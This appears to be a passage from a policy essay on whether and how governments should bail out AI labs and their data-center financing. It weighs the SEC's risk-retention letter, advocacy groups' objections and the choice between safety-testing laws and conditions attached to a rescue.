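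The staff's reasoning is a sensible reading of the definition, because a mortgage ends when the borrower repays it, whereas the owner of a data center still has a building after repaying investors. But according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* (2026), the letter has "no legal force or effect", and it lists buildings, power equipment and land among the assets but doesn't mention chips. Borrowing in these deals reaches at most 70 percent of a property's appraised value, so the property's price can fall a good deal before investors lose money.

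The letter still isn't a rescue, because it came before any default and moved no existing loss to taxpayers. But it could make a rescue more likely, since sponsors with less to lose have less reason to be careful. It could also make a rescue harder to design, because officials would know less about who held the debt. The SEC's staff asked for nothing from the labs in return, and a letter interpreting a financial definition would have been a poor place to ask.

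The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that the US government has already started bailing out the industry. Its list includes federal investments in AI companies, tax credits, export promotion and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. But the Institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures are subsidies that don't fit that definition. Microsoft, for example, has a AAA credit rating and would not have collapsed without the plant. The government could have attached conditions to some of these subsidies while the companies were healthy and wanted to expand.

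### The case against any bailout

Critics of bailouts would reject even a carefully written rescue. The Open Markets Institute argues that AI companies are neither vital to the economy nor strategically important, that their failure wouldn't spread as a bank's can, and that other policies would handle the damage better. It adds that bailouts encourage more reckless bets and weaken trust in democracy. The past bailouts it describes also give good reason to doubt that officials would negotiate hard. Citigroup received nearly half a trillion dollars of federal support during the financial crisis, much of it without conditions, and the insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue.

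The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, also opposes taking shares in return for help. Its op-ed in The American Prospect, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), points out that bankruptcy wipes out shareholders but the data centers and intellectual property survive. Much of the article is political advice to Democrats, who it claims suffered heavy election losses because of the 2008 rescue. The advice may be good electorally, but it doesn't help an official judge whether a particular rescue would do more harm than good.

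The campaign is also narrower than the number of publications suggests. Matthew Scherer wrote the Open Markets Institute's report and co-wrote the article on the permitting bill with Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who also worked on the Revolving Door Project's op-ed.

Their argument works best against guaranteeing existing bonds or saving shareholders. It is weaker against a small loan during bankruptcy that pays security engineers to keep guarding a lab's model files and lets the owners take their losses.

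### A law or a rescue

A law can bind every lab, including one with no debt and no need for help. It doesn't lapse when a company repays a loan, and a lab can't avoid it by renting from another cloud operator. It may also cost each lab less. In the data center example, part of the $200 million cost of delaying a release comes from customers who try a competitor's model. If the competitor had to wait too, fewer customers would leave.

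Under a law like Illinois's audit law for large AI developers, a lab's duties depend on what it develops, so the state doesn't have to trace the lab's loans or wait for it to run short of cash. But Congress could override a state law, and an audit can reveal a problem without giving anyone the power to delay a release. A rescue contract could provide that power.

Supporters of rescue terms can reply that a crisis may produce rules a legislature would never pass. A lab facing bankruptcy might accept a veto over its releases after years of lobbying against one.

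But the government also has to want those terms. The current administration has forbidden mandatory licensing, and Trump has said that he won't allow "robust regulation" of AI, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer. Officials who oppose such rules would probably negotiate the rescue. They would also be in a hurry, and past crises suggest that hurried officials settle for limits on pay and dividends. Congress could insist on more if the rescue needed its money, as it did with Chrysler in 1979. The permitting bill shows that Congress can still pass major legislation with votes from both parties, though the bill's rules for data centers concern electricity costs, not model safety.

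A government that can pass a testing law should therefore do so before anyone needs a rescue. If it can't, it should at least write the testing agreement in advance, because nobody will have time to decide which models it covers once an operator runs out of cash. The agreement could end as soon as an equally strict law covered every large lab. A lab bound by the agreement when its competitors were not would then have a good reason to lobby for that law.
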